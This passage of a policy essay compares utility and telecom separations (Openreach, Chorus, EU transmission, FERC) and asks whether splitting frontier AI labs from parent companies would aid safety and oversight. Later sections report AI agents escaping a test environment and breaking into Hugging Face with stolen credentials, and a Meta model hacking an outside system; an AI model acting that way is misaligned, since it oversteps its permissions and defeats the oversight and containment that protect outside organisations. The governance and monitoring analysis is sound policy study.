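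In September 2026 Ofcom blocked a discount that Openreach had offered broadband companies, worth £35 off the connection charge and £9.50 off the monthly rent for each customer new to its network. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom set precedent by banning price cut on Openreach's UK broadband lines*, reports that Ofcom thought competing networks might not recover their costs if they matched it. Openreach answered that regulation should not "protect poor business models". Ofcom let most of its other discounts through. A fully independent Openreach would have had the same reason to make the offer, because the rivals at risk were other networks, not other broadband sellers. Separating Openreach from BT removes its reason to favour BT's retail business but leaves it just as dominant.

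### Chorus and the full split

New Zealand went further than Britain. In 2008 its government imposed functional separation on Telecom New Zealand, much as Britain had done with BT. It then decided to help pay for a national fibre network, but refused to fund any company that also sold broadband to the public. Telecom's shareholders voted almost unanimously to split the company. The network business, Chorus, became an independent listed company at the end of 2011, about six months after winning the contract for 24 of the 33 fibre areas. The government agreed to contribute up to NZ$929 million.

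The split was quick partly because the functional separation had already divided much of the staff and many of the systems. The split was voluntary only in a narrow sense, since Telecom would otherwise have faced a subsidized competitor in most of its market.

When a regulator cuts the wholesale price, an integrated company loses money on its network, but its retail arm buys more cheaply. Chorus, an independent network company, had no retail arm to offset the loss. In November 2013 the Commerce Commission, New Zealand's competition regulator, roughly halved one part of the monthly charge for copper broadband, from NZ$21.46 to NZ$10.92. Chorus warned that it might be unable to fund the fibre network, and it stopped paying dividends for a time. The commission later settled on higher prices.

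By the end of 2022, fibre was available to about 87% of New Zealanders. Government funding was part of the same deal as the split, so it is impossible to say how much the change of ownership achieved by itself. Britain reached 77% without making BT sell Openreach, though it started much later and rival networks built part of the coverage.

### Europe's three models

An electricity company may generate power, carry it over high-voltage transmission lines, distribute it through local wires and sell it to customers. The European Union concentrated on transmission, and in 2003 it required integrated companies to put their transmission networks into legally separate businesses. In 2007 the European Commission concluded that this had not prevented discrimination.

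A German case shows what discrimination can look like. A grid operator must keep buying small amounts of power at short notice to balance supply and demand. The Commission suspected that E.ON's grid business was buying this power from E.ON's own plants at high prices and passing the cost on to customers. E.ON denied breaking the law but agreed in 2008 to sell its transmission network, which a Dutch grid company bought.

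The Commission wanted every company to sell its transmission network or let someone else run it. France, Germany and several other countries objected, and the 2009 electricity and gas directives let countries choose among three models.

| Model | Who owns the lines | Who runs them and plans new ones | Main protection for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership unbundling | A company with no controlling tie to generators or suppliers | The same company | The owner has no power stations to favour |
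| Independent system operator | The integrated group | An outside company | The owner must finance or allow investments that the operator plans and the regulator approves |
| Independent transmission operator | A subsidiary of the integrated group | The same subsidiary | Rules on staff, boards, branding and systems, with a compliance officer and a regulator who can enforce the investment plan |

The independent transmission operator was the French and German compromise, and the directive sets detailed rules for it. Most of its senior managers must not have worked for the rest of the group in the three years before their appointment, and they may not go back for four years after they leave. The operator cannot share offices or computer systems with the group's generating and selling businesses. Each year it gives the regulator a ten-year plan for the network, and if it fails to build what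 it planned, the regulator can order the investment or put it out to tender. These provisions address the problem Ofcom later found at Openreach, whose parent could decide what to build.

France used this model for RTE, the transmission arm of the state-controlled electricity company EDF. According to Ofcom, most members of the board that runs RTE day to day are independent of EDF. A supervisory board decides on debt and dividends, and a third of its members come from EDF. EDF sold just under half of RTE to French public investors in 2017. Most EU countries chose ownership unbundling for electricity, and hardly any chose the independent system operator model.

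### Open access in the United States

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity trade between American states, considered forcing utilities to move transmission into separate companies but decided that this was unnecessary. Instead, Order 888, issued in April 1996, required each utility to offer its transmission lines to others on published terms, use the same terms for its own wholesale sales, and quote separate prices for generation and transmission. FERC expected the order to save $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year.

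Its companion, Order 889, required employees who operated a utility's transmission system to work independently of those who sold its power. Traders could not enter the control room to find out which lines would be full the next day, and transmission staff could not tip them off. Utilities had to post available capacity on a public electronic system, where their own traders would see it at the same time as everyone else.

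FERC had trouble deciding where the barriers should go. It extended them to more kinds of affiliate in 2003, a federal court struck down the extension for gas pipelines in 2006, and in 2008 FERC returned to rules based on what each employee does. The barriers also did not end distrust. FERC acknowledged in 1999 that rivals still feared discrimination, and in 2007 it found that utilities had too much freedom in calculating how much capacity was available, which meant a utility could obey every rule on who talked to whom and still use that freedom to report that a line was full.

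FERC responded by encouraging utilities to hand control of their lines to regional operators that own no power stations. The utilities keep the lines and earn a return on them, much as in Europe's independent system operator model, while the regional operator decides which plants run. In a 2022 article in the American Economic Review, Steve Cicala compared hourly costs at power plants as different areas switched to regional markets between 1999 and 2012. He found that production costs fell by about 5%, or $3 billion a year, mostly because cheaper plants ran more often. His estimate covers the combined effect of the market and the independent operator, neither of which required utilities to sell their lines.

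### How much efficiency does a split lose?

An integrated utility can repair a power station while the line beside it is also out of service, and it can put new plants where the network has room. Two companies must arrange such things by contract. Economists estimate what that costs by comparing the expense of one company that does both jobs with the expense of two specialists:

loss = [C(G, 0) + C(0, N) − C(G, N)] / C(G, N)

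C(G, N) is the cost of generating an amount G and running a network that delivers N. C(G, 0) and C(0, N) are the costs of doing each alone. If the integrated utility spends $100 million, and separate generation and network companies would spend $60 million and $55 million, the loss from separation is 15% of the integrated utility's cost.

In a 2002 study of 147 American utilities, John Kwoka found that integration saved a typical utility more than a quarter of its costs. Roland Meyer, using American data from 2001 to 2008, found in 2012 that the effect of separation depended heavily on where the split fell. He estimated that separating generation from everything else would raise costs by 19% to 26%. Keeping generation and retail together but separating them from the networks would raise costs by 8% to 10%, and separating only transmission would raise them by about 4%. European ownership unbundling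 is closest to separating only transmission. But Klaus Gugler and colleagues, who studied large European utilities, estimated the loss from separating generation and transmission at about 14% for a medium-sized company and over 20% for the largest.

The high figures are somewhat doubtful. Few utilities in these samples only generated power or only ran a network, so the researchers had to estimate the costs of such companies mostly from utilities that did both. The formula also assumes that competition doesn't affect how hard managers work. Generators often became cheaper to run after they were separated or exposed to markets. Kira Fabrizio, Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram found in 2007 that plants in American states preparing to open their markets cut labour and other non-fuel costs by 3% to 5% compared with similar plants elsewhere. Lucas Davis and Wolfram found that nuclear reactors produced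 about 10% more after utilities had sold them or moved them into competitive markets, mainly because they spent less time out of service.

Some of the loss appears to be real, though, and to fall on the remaining network business. Kwoka, Michael Pollitt and Sanem Sergici followed American electricity distribution companies from 1994 to 2003. Companies that sold power stations because their state required it became less efficient at running their local wires. Separation had no such effect on companies that sold by choice, perhaps because those with the most to lose from a split had kept their plants if they could.

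### What happened to prices and investment

Britain broke up its state-owned electricity generator, the CEGB, in 1990, creating three generating companies and a separate national grid. David Newbery and Michael Pollitt estimated in 1997 that costs were about 5% lower than they would otherwise have been. Shareholders received most of the gain and consumers very little. The government privatized the industry and introduced competition at the same time, so the 5% reflects the combined effect of the breakup, privatization and competition.

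Pollitt reviewed the international evidence in 2008 and favoured ownership unbundling for transmission because the electricity markets that worked better tended to have it. Later studies were less favourable to ownership unbundling, the strictest form of separation. Christian Growitsch and Marcus Stronzik examined gas prices in 18 EU countries over 19 years and found that legal unbundling lowered customers' prices, while going further to ownership unbundling made no measurable difference. In electricity, Gugler and colleagues compared 16 European countries between 1998 and 2008 and found that ownership unbundling was associated with lower investment. They interpreted this as a trade-off in which stronger competition gives companies less reason to invest for the future.

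These country comparisons are fragile because a government that forces a sale usually changes other rules in the same few years, and only a handful of countries changed at any one time. Lower grid investment may also reflect less waste. Pollitt's later work with Paul Nillesen avoids some of these problems by following one country. In 1998 New Zealand ordered its local electricity companies to choose between owning wires and selling power. Nillesen and Pollitt found that the wires businesses became cheaper to run and more reliable afterwards, but that the reform did not bring the intended retail competition. Most of the companies sold their customers to the big generators, so separating retail from the wires led to retail merging with generation.

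In the United States, too, lower costs do not always reach customers. Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal found that in states that opened their electricity markets, generation costs fell somewhat, but sellers raised their margins by more, so prices rose. Separation removed the utility's reason to favour its own plants, but also much of the regulator's control over what those plants could charge.

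### Which rung worked, and at what price

The degree of separation a government needed depended on the kind of favouritism it wanted to stop. In Britain, functional separation with strict equivalence was enough to get rivals the same broadband lines as BT, but changing which lines BT built took a board with a duty to all of Openreach's customers. In electricity, taking grid operation away from the utility achieved most of what a sale could have, because daily decisions about which plants run matter so much. AT&T's break-up is the best case for a change of ownership, because years of lawsuits and conduct rules had failed to get rivals an equal connection.

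| Separation | Rung | How long it took | What regulators still had to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Ownership | Two years from the settlement, nine from the lawsuit | Entry into forbidden markets; charges for local connections |
| Openreach, 2005 | Functional | Months to set up, years to separate computer systems | Equal treatment; late installations |
| Openreach, 2017 | Legal | 19 months from BT's offer to the end of the staff transfer | Access, price squeezes and targeted discounts |
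| Chorus | Ownership | About six months, after three years of functional separation | Wholesale prices |
| EU transmission, 2009 | A choice of three | Nearly three years from the directive to the deadline | Staff moves and investment plans in the groups that stayed whole |

Nobody has published the full cost of any of these separations. BT said it had spent about £1 billion separating computer systems after 2005, but it was then arguing against further separation and had reason to give a high figure. The legal separation of 2017 cost less than it might have because Ofcom accepted the existing systems and left BT's claim on Openreach's cash in place. The larger harms, such as a decade without voice mail or two owners' failure to plan a power station and a transmission line together, never appear in a company's accounts.

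## Would separation make frontier AI safer or easier to oversee?

A separate lab might be safer because it has less reason to hurry, because outsiders can see more of what it does, or because its failures stay inside it. The first reason is the most convincing and the last is the least.

### Could a separate lab afford to wait?

Suppose a lab discovers a week before launch that its new model sometimes helps people break into computer networks, and that a fix will take three months. The delay would cost the lab $1 billion in sales and its parent another $3 billion, because search users and cloud customers would move to rivals. An executive who answers for the whole group has $4 billion at stake, compared with $1 billion for the head of an independent lab. These figures are invented, but Google puts one family of models into nearly everything it sells, so a delay would probably cost the group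 much more than it would cost the lab alone.

A parent that keeps its shares in a legally separate lab still bears the $3 billion loss and chooses the lab's directors. Only a change of ownership would remove that loss from the lab's decision, and contracts would then bring back some of the pressure. Google's search business, for example, would want a contract that set a delivery date for the next Gemini and let it buy from OpenAI if the lab missed that date.

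A sale also cuts the lab off from its parent's money. Suppose the independent lab has $2 billion in the bank and expects to spend $1.5 billion more than it earns over those three months. If it launches on time, it ends the quarter with $500 million. If it waits, it runs out of cash unless investors put more money into a lab that has just missed a launch. Alphabet could absorb the whole $4 billion. So although a sale frees the lab from its parent's deadlines, it also makes missing a deadline more dangerous to the lab.

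A rich parent company can give an AI lab time for slow research, but its wealth doesn't ensure that the lab does any. DeepMind ran at a loss for years under Google, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts 13 DeepMind publications in 2023 on technical research relevant to extreme risks, against 7 from Anthropic and 2 from OpenAI. But Meta, another very profitable company, had none that year and only nine by the end of May 2026. Anthropic has led the count since the start of 2025, with 28 publications to DeepMind's 16.

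OpenAI showed in 2026 that a lab without a parent company can pause. In July it revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. In early August OpenAI also found that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had hacking ability at the "critical" danger level defined in its own safety framework.

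OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. The company admitted that securing its systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It stopped again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains the controls it now applies from training to release.

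OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so commercial pressure did not rule out a pause. But both stoppages followed a security failure and lasted about two weeks or less, and Astra models have since gone on sale. A lab would find it harder to wait a year. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour internally. He also argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. Its head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had recently left, so fear of losing more staff may have made the company more cautious, despite the pressure to move quickly to keep customers.

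Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic, which was also preparing a share sale, said that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models. It may have been right about its own models, but two standalone developers facing similar investors still reached opposite decisions in the same week.

Both independent labs and those inside large technology companies have also weakened their promises to pause development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026 on the grounds that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals continue.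 DeepMind could make the same argument after a split from Google, because it would have the same rivals.

### What could a supervisor see?

A supervisor of frontier AI wants to know how much computing power went into a model, what the tests for dangerous abilities found, what has gone wrong in use, and who decided on the release. Separation makes computing power easier to track, because an independent lab has to buy or rent its chips under contract, and a jump in the bill would reveal that a large training run was under way.

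Separation would also make decisions easier to trace. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives. A separate company would have a board that keeps minutes and whose directors a court could question.

Accounts and minutes would not reveal much about test results or incidents. Auditors check a company's revenue every year, but almost no developer gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The institute's reviewers criticized both DeepMind and Anthropic, which has no parent company, for this. A supervisor would need a separate legal power to demand records of tests and incidents, and could use that power on an undivided company too.

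Separation could also make oversight easier by requiring earlier reports on models that a company now uses internally before releasing them. OpenAI was the only developer in the index to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it indicated that the testing finished only after broad use by its own staff. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires a developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use. Google's engineers can therefore work with a new Gemini for months without triggering that duty. If DeepMind had different owners, giving the model to Google's engineers would normally count as deployment, although the law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

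Much of the risk, however, arises after the lab finishes its work. A model that behaves well in tests may cause trouble once the parent company lets it read email, browse the web and make payments. The people who run the parent's products see the trouble first, and separation might keep them from telling the lab. American rules that separate electricity traders from transmission staff do so by blocking information. A similar rule at Google would stop DeepMind from seeing search records, including those that show someone coaxing Gemini into writing malicious software.

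Lawmakers could exempt safety data, but a record of how people misuse a model is also a record of how people use it, which makes it valuable for training the next model. Someone would therefore have to check what the lab did with the data, and separation was supposed to make that kind of policing unnecessary.

A lab that left Google would also lose the protection of Google's security engineers, who defend one of the world's most attacked companies. It could hire its own engineers or buy the service, but probably not at the same standard in the first year. Passing models between companies also creates risks. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system over the internet after an independent testing company working with Meta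 set up its systems wrongly. Outside testing is still worth having, but each additional company that handles a dangerous model adds another chance for something to go wrong.

### Where the danger sits

The containment argument is modeled on bank ring-fencing, which protects a vital business from a risky one. The comparison fails on an important point, because the dangerous part of an AI company is the model, which would be inside the fenced-off unit.

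| | Bank ring-fence | Network separation | Separate frontier AI unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should benefit | Depositors and taxpayers | Rivals that rent the network, and their customers | The public |
| Where the danger starts | The investment bank | The owner's wish to favour its own business | The model |
| How it spreads | Losses on loans and shared capital | Prices, delays and investment decisions | Copies, users and connected computers |
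| What can stop it | Separate capital and a limit on lending | Equal terms or a different owner | Secure computers, testing and a decision not to release |

The law caps how much a ring-fenced bank may lend to the rest of its group, so regulators can calculate the most it could lose on those loans. Nobody can set such a limit for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies the file has all of them, whichever subsidiary owned it. The agents reached Hugging Face over the internet, even though it was not an affiliate of OpenAI and had lent it nothing.

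The barriers that might have stopped them are technical. After the breach, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of computers that run code written by its models and cut more of them off from the internet. It also widened its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity that triggered it. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses also relies on isolation, using sealed rooms and filtered air, and its safety depends little on who owns it.

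Corporate separation could make it easier for a government to halt an AI lab's work. A regulator might hesitate to order a halt at an undivided Google if it feared disrupting Gmail or the cloud systems that hospitals use. If the lab had its own computers and staff, the regulator could stop it and leave those services running, much as separation makes a failing bank easier to resolve. The benefit shrinks as other services come to depend on the lab's model. A hospital that uses Gemini to sort its scans would lose Gemini in a halt whether the lab was a division of Google or an independent company.

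Legal separation limits the parent's losses, but it may leave everyone else worse off. If a model built by a lab within Google caused $50 billion of damage and a court held the developer liable, the victims could claim against all of Google's assets. If the lab were instead a subsidiary worth $10 billion, they could normally collect only $10 billion, because courts rarely make shareholders pay a company's debts. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article. The subsidiary's managers would weigh the cost of precautions against a loss of $10 billion, even though the accident could do $50 billion of damage. A law could require the parent to guarantee the lab's debts, or the lab to carry insurance, but then separation would no longer protect the parent.

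Network separation is an even poorer guide, because equal access to a dangerous model would spread it further. The American regional grid operators are a partial exception, because they took over decisions from the utilities while the utilities kept the lines. A comparable rule for AI would let Google keep Gemini but have an independent body decide when a new version may be released, so the decision would no longer belong to the company that profits from it.

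### How do the two kinds of developer compare?

If separation made labs safer, standalone developers might score better on safety than integrated ones. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index allows a rough comparison. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3.

| Developer | Kind | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance grade | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
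|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Standalone | 2.66 | B | 46 |
| OpenAI | Standalone | 2.28 | C | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | Integrated | 2.01 | C− | 40 |
| Meta | Integrated | 1.32 | D+ | 9 |
| Z.ai | Standalone | 0.88 | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Integrated | 0.87 | D− | 4 |
| xAI | Integrated | 0.65 | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Standalone | 0.47 | F | 0 |
| Mistral | Standalone | 0.33 | F | 0 |

The five standalone developers average 1.32 grade points and the four integrated ones 1.21, which is hardly a difference. Counting DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, as integrated rather than standalone widens the gap to about half a grade point. Among the five American-owned developers, the two standalone ones come first and second, which would happen by chance one time in ten if ownership had no effect.

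Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of ownership from everything else that differs between them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic partly because they wanted more attention to safety. People with such concerns may choose to work outside big companies, and their labs may score well because of their staff rather than their ownership. The Chinese companies also have different legal duties and publish less. Mistral, a French company, came last despite having no parent.

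The index is also partly circular. One governance indicator grades a company's legal structure and gives credit for binding commitments that limit shareholders' power. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such commitments, while the evidence sheet describes DeepMind only as a "for-profit company (part of Google)." A better score on that indicator is therefore not evidence that the structure works. This explains only part of Anthropic's advantage, since it leads in four of the other five areas. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, and one of its indicators rewards companies for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

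A developer that changed owners would make a better test than a comparison between different companies. xAI comes closest. SpaceX bought it between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh. But other factors may explain the fall. The summer edition added indicators on real-world harms and military use, and its reviewers criticised xAI for sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people, including minors, a scandal that broke before the merger. xAI had also given up its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider society as well as shareholders, in May 2024. Meta rose from sixth to fourth without changing owners.

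Release decisions don't differ clearly between integrated companies and standalone labs either. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty-three British parliamentarians signed the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which asked Google DeepMind to honour its safety commitments and was organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

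The reviewers found weak restraints on management in both groups. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework gives the company's board no power over deployment, and xAI's does not specify who has authority to decide. Separation would give a lab its own board but would not ensure that the board could stop a release.

### Can an independent board survive inside a parent?

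Giving a lab a board that its parent company could not overrule might provide some of the benefits of separation without a sale. DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate something like this. The best-known example is the independent board that Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, had under Unilever.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override the parent to protect the brand's social mission. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a later conflict between the board and Unilever, drawing on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven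 American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion.

In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that directors who guard a company's mission will harm investors and also defeat their own purpose. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days.

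The harm to investors is hard to measure. Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the months after the announcement, but rising costs and a failed attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business also hurt its shares in that period. Fried thinks the directors had too much power, since they could hurt Unilever and Unilever could not easily remove them. But from the directors' perspective, they had too little, because Unilever could still give the disputed rights to someone else.

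A safety board at DeepMind would have the same weakness. If it voted to hold back a model but Google owned the weights and employed the engineers, Google could license the model to another subsidiary and move the team there. To enforce its decision, the board would need control of the weights and some assurance that Google could not cut off the lab's budget after the vote. Ofcom refused to give Openreach a budget guarantee of that kind because of the cost to BT's pension scheme.

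A unit can also be called independent without having much independence. When Microsoft offered to hire Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive promised that the new group would "operate as an independent entity within Microsoft" (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The group would not have answered to OpenAI's nonprofit board, the one body whose job was to put the mission ahead of investors, and nothing in the offer suggested that the group could refuse Microsoft.

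Anthropic has tried to avoid the Ben & Jerry's problem by limiting its guardians' power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board, but a large enough majority of investors can abolish the trust. Fried calls this workable because guardians who fear removal will back off before they do much damage. That should reassure investors more than people worried about dangerous models, since the guardians would feel the most pressure to back off when a delay was most expensive. Anthropic's arrangement has not yet been tested in this way. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has stronger formal powers. It appoints every director of the business, and its safety committee can veto decisions, but the two boards overlap, which weakens that check.

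Only these three companies have ever given such guardians power over investors, according to Gioino, so their record is weak evidence. A board created by statute might last longer than these guardians, because neither a parent company nor a majority of investors could abolish it.

### Who can dismiss the safety staff?

A board can act only on what it knows. In OpenAI's 2024 arrangements, a Preparedness Team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to inform the company's leaders and the board. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) pointed out that the chief executive chose the group's members, so the board was supposed to check the chief executive using information from people the chief executive had appointed and could remove.

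Caputo's remedy borrows from agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be dismissed only for cause, and its money does not come from Congress. A lab's safety staff would have similar protection against removal. They would report directly to the board, which would approve appointments, and a reserved fund would pay for their work even if the company's growth slowed. Fan and Nguyen would change corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board, but Caputo argues that board oversight alone has not worked.

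A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why this matters in a company with no parent. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of a pattern of misconduct in handling sensitive information. OpenAI did not publish details or link the dismissals to METR, and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

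The three dispute this. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave verbally was how Korbak had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job." Wang was told the problem was access to an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on a request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, and said they feared the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to tell who is right.

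Caputo's protections might not have saved their jobs, since misusing confidential information is an ordinary reason for dismissal. But OpenAI would have had to prove the misconduct to someone other than the managers who accused them. That requirement would also help an honest company, because its remaining staff would have less reason to suspect it of punishing candour.

Google could adopt the same rules without selling DeepMind, by applying them to the 90-person team it moved into global affairs. Caputo accepts that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use money that might have gone into useful products, and thinks outside regulation would still be necessary. Protecting staff from dismissal also makes it harder to remove people who are bad at the job, which matters in a field where the right tests change every few months.

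### Would more separate companies race harder?

Selling DeepMind would not by itself add a competitor, because DeepMind already competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and would continue to under new owners. The number of frontier labs would rise if Google then built a replacement, much as Microsoft set up its own frontier team after years of relying on OpenAI. The Sanders bill would prevent this by keeping the former parent company out of AI.

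In "Racing to the Precipice," a 2013 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can gain speed by giving up safety. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own and has no reason to give up safety. When e is 1, a rival's win is as bad as a disaster, so the team might as well risk a disaster to win.

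"Racing to the Precipice", which models competition between AI development teams, finds that extra teams and extra enmity between them can both raise the danger of an AI disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This somewhat weakens the case for visibility, because published accounts that help a supervisor would also show rivals how far ahead or behind a lab is. A supervisor could avoid that by reading the records in private.

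Separation may raise e, because if OpenAI builds the dominant AI system, Alphabet still has YouTube and a cloud business, while an independent DeepMind might have nothing. But Google already has plenty of reason to fear losing, since it has been defending its search business against chatbots. A split would also let Google buy models for its search engine from whichever lab had the best one that month, so DeepMind would have to compete for its largest customer. Losing Alphabet's cash would have the opposite effect by slowing DeepMind down, and the model does not show which effect would be larger.

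Employees of both independent AI labs and large technology companies describe much the same problem. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone. According to TNW's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, and Google's head of AI safety and Meta's chief scientist signed it.

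### Can competitors agree to be careful?

Labs could escape the trap by cooperating, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways they might cooperate: testing each other's models, reporting incidents and near misses, sharing safety methods or computing power, building models together for safety research, setting common standards, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

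AI labs already cooperate on safety in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed that year to share safety information. OpenAI has said it will develop standards with other labs "with or without government support." Sharing a warning about a newly discovered weakness carries little legal risk, as long as the labs do not also exchange prices or launch dates.

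A joint pause is legally much riskier, because competitors who agree to delay their products are agreeing to restrict output. American courts have been unsympathetic to the defence that competition is unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not make its own exception. A narrow agreement to wait for specific tests might fare better than a ban on bidding, but labs could not be sure of that.

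Courts and regulators have some reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI labs could likewise agree on a safety standard that excludes a cheaper rival, or use a pause to protect sales of their existing models.

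Separation would add somewhat to these difficulties. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a parent and a subsidiary it wholly owns cannot illegally conspire with each other, so Sundar Pichai can order DeepMind and the cloud division to hold back a model together. If DeepMind were sold, the two would need a contract. Courts usually treat agreements between a supplier and its customer more leniently than agreements between rivals, so a clause that delayed delivery until tests were complete would probably be legal. An agreement between DeepMind and OpenAI would carry more legal risk, but that risk already exists and would be the same whoever owned DeepMind.

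Legal uncertainty may deter cooperation that antitrust law would allow. In 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination is permissible. Felstead proposes new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing. A government could also order the pause. Labs that stopped because a statute required it would not be making an agreement, so they would face much less antitrust risk.

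## Can products, data, computing power and cash be walled off in practice?

Ofcom could separate Openreach from BT because the network had a clear physical boundary, which a frontier AI unit lacks. The unit's models are built into the parent's products, run on its chips and learn from its users' data. A law would need a different barrier for each of these links, and some barriers would work much better than others.

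### Where does the unit end?

A frontier model passes through several teams before anyone uses it. The lab first trains a general model on a huge body of text, images and code, then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. A product team may fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, to improve its shopping answers, for instance. Engineers then connect it to a search index or an inbox. Haynes (2026) reports in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search are becoming one product, so it is not obvious where a wall could go within Google's own products.

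If the lab included only the teams that run the first training stage, the fine-tuning teams would stay with the parent. They would need a copy of the weights and could accidentally undo some of the lab's safety work. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model even on harmless examples can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. If the lab instead included everyone who alters a model, it would take in parts of Search, YouTube and Android, and would then have its own products to protect.

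The most practical boundary is to let only the unit hold the model's weights and have the parent use the model through the same paid interface (API) as outside customers. A Search team that wanted a special version would send its examples to the unit, which would fine-tune the model, test it and run it. AI companies already sell this service to outsiders. Google's existing API is large enough to give a regulator prices and terms to compare. It handles nearly 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, up 40% in three months, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

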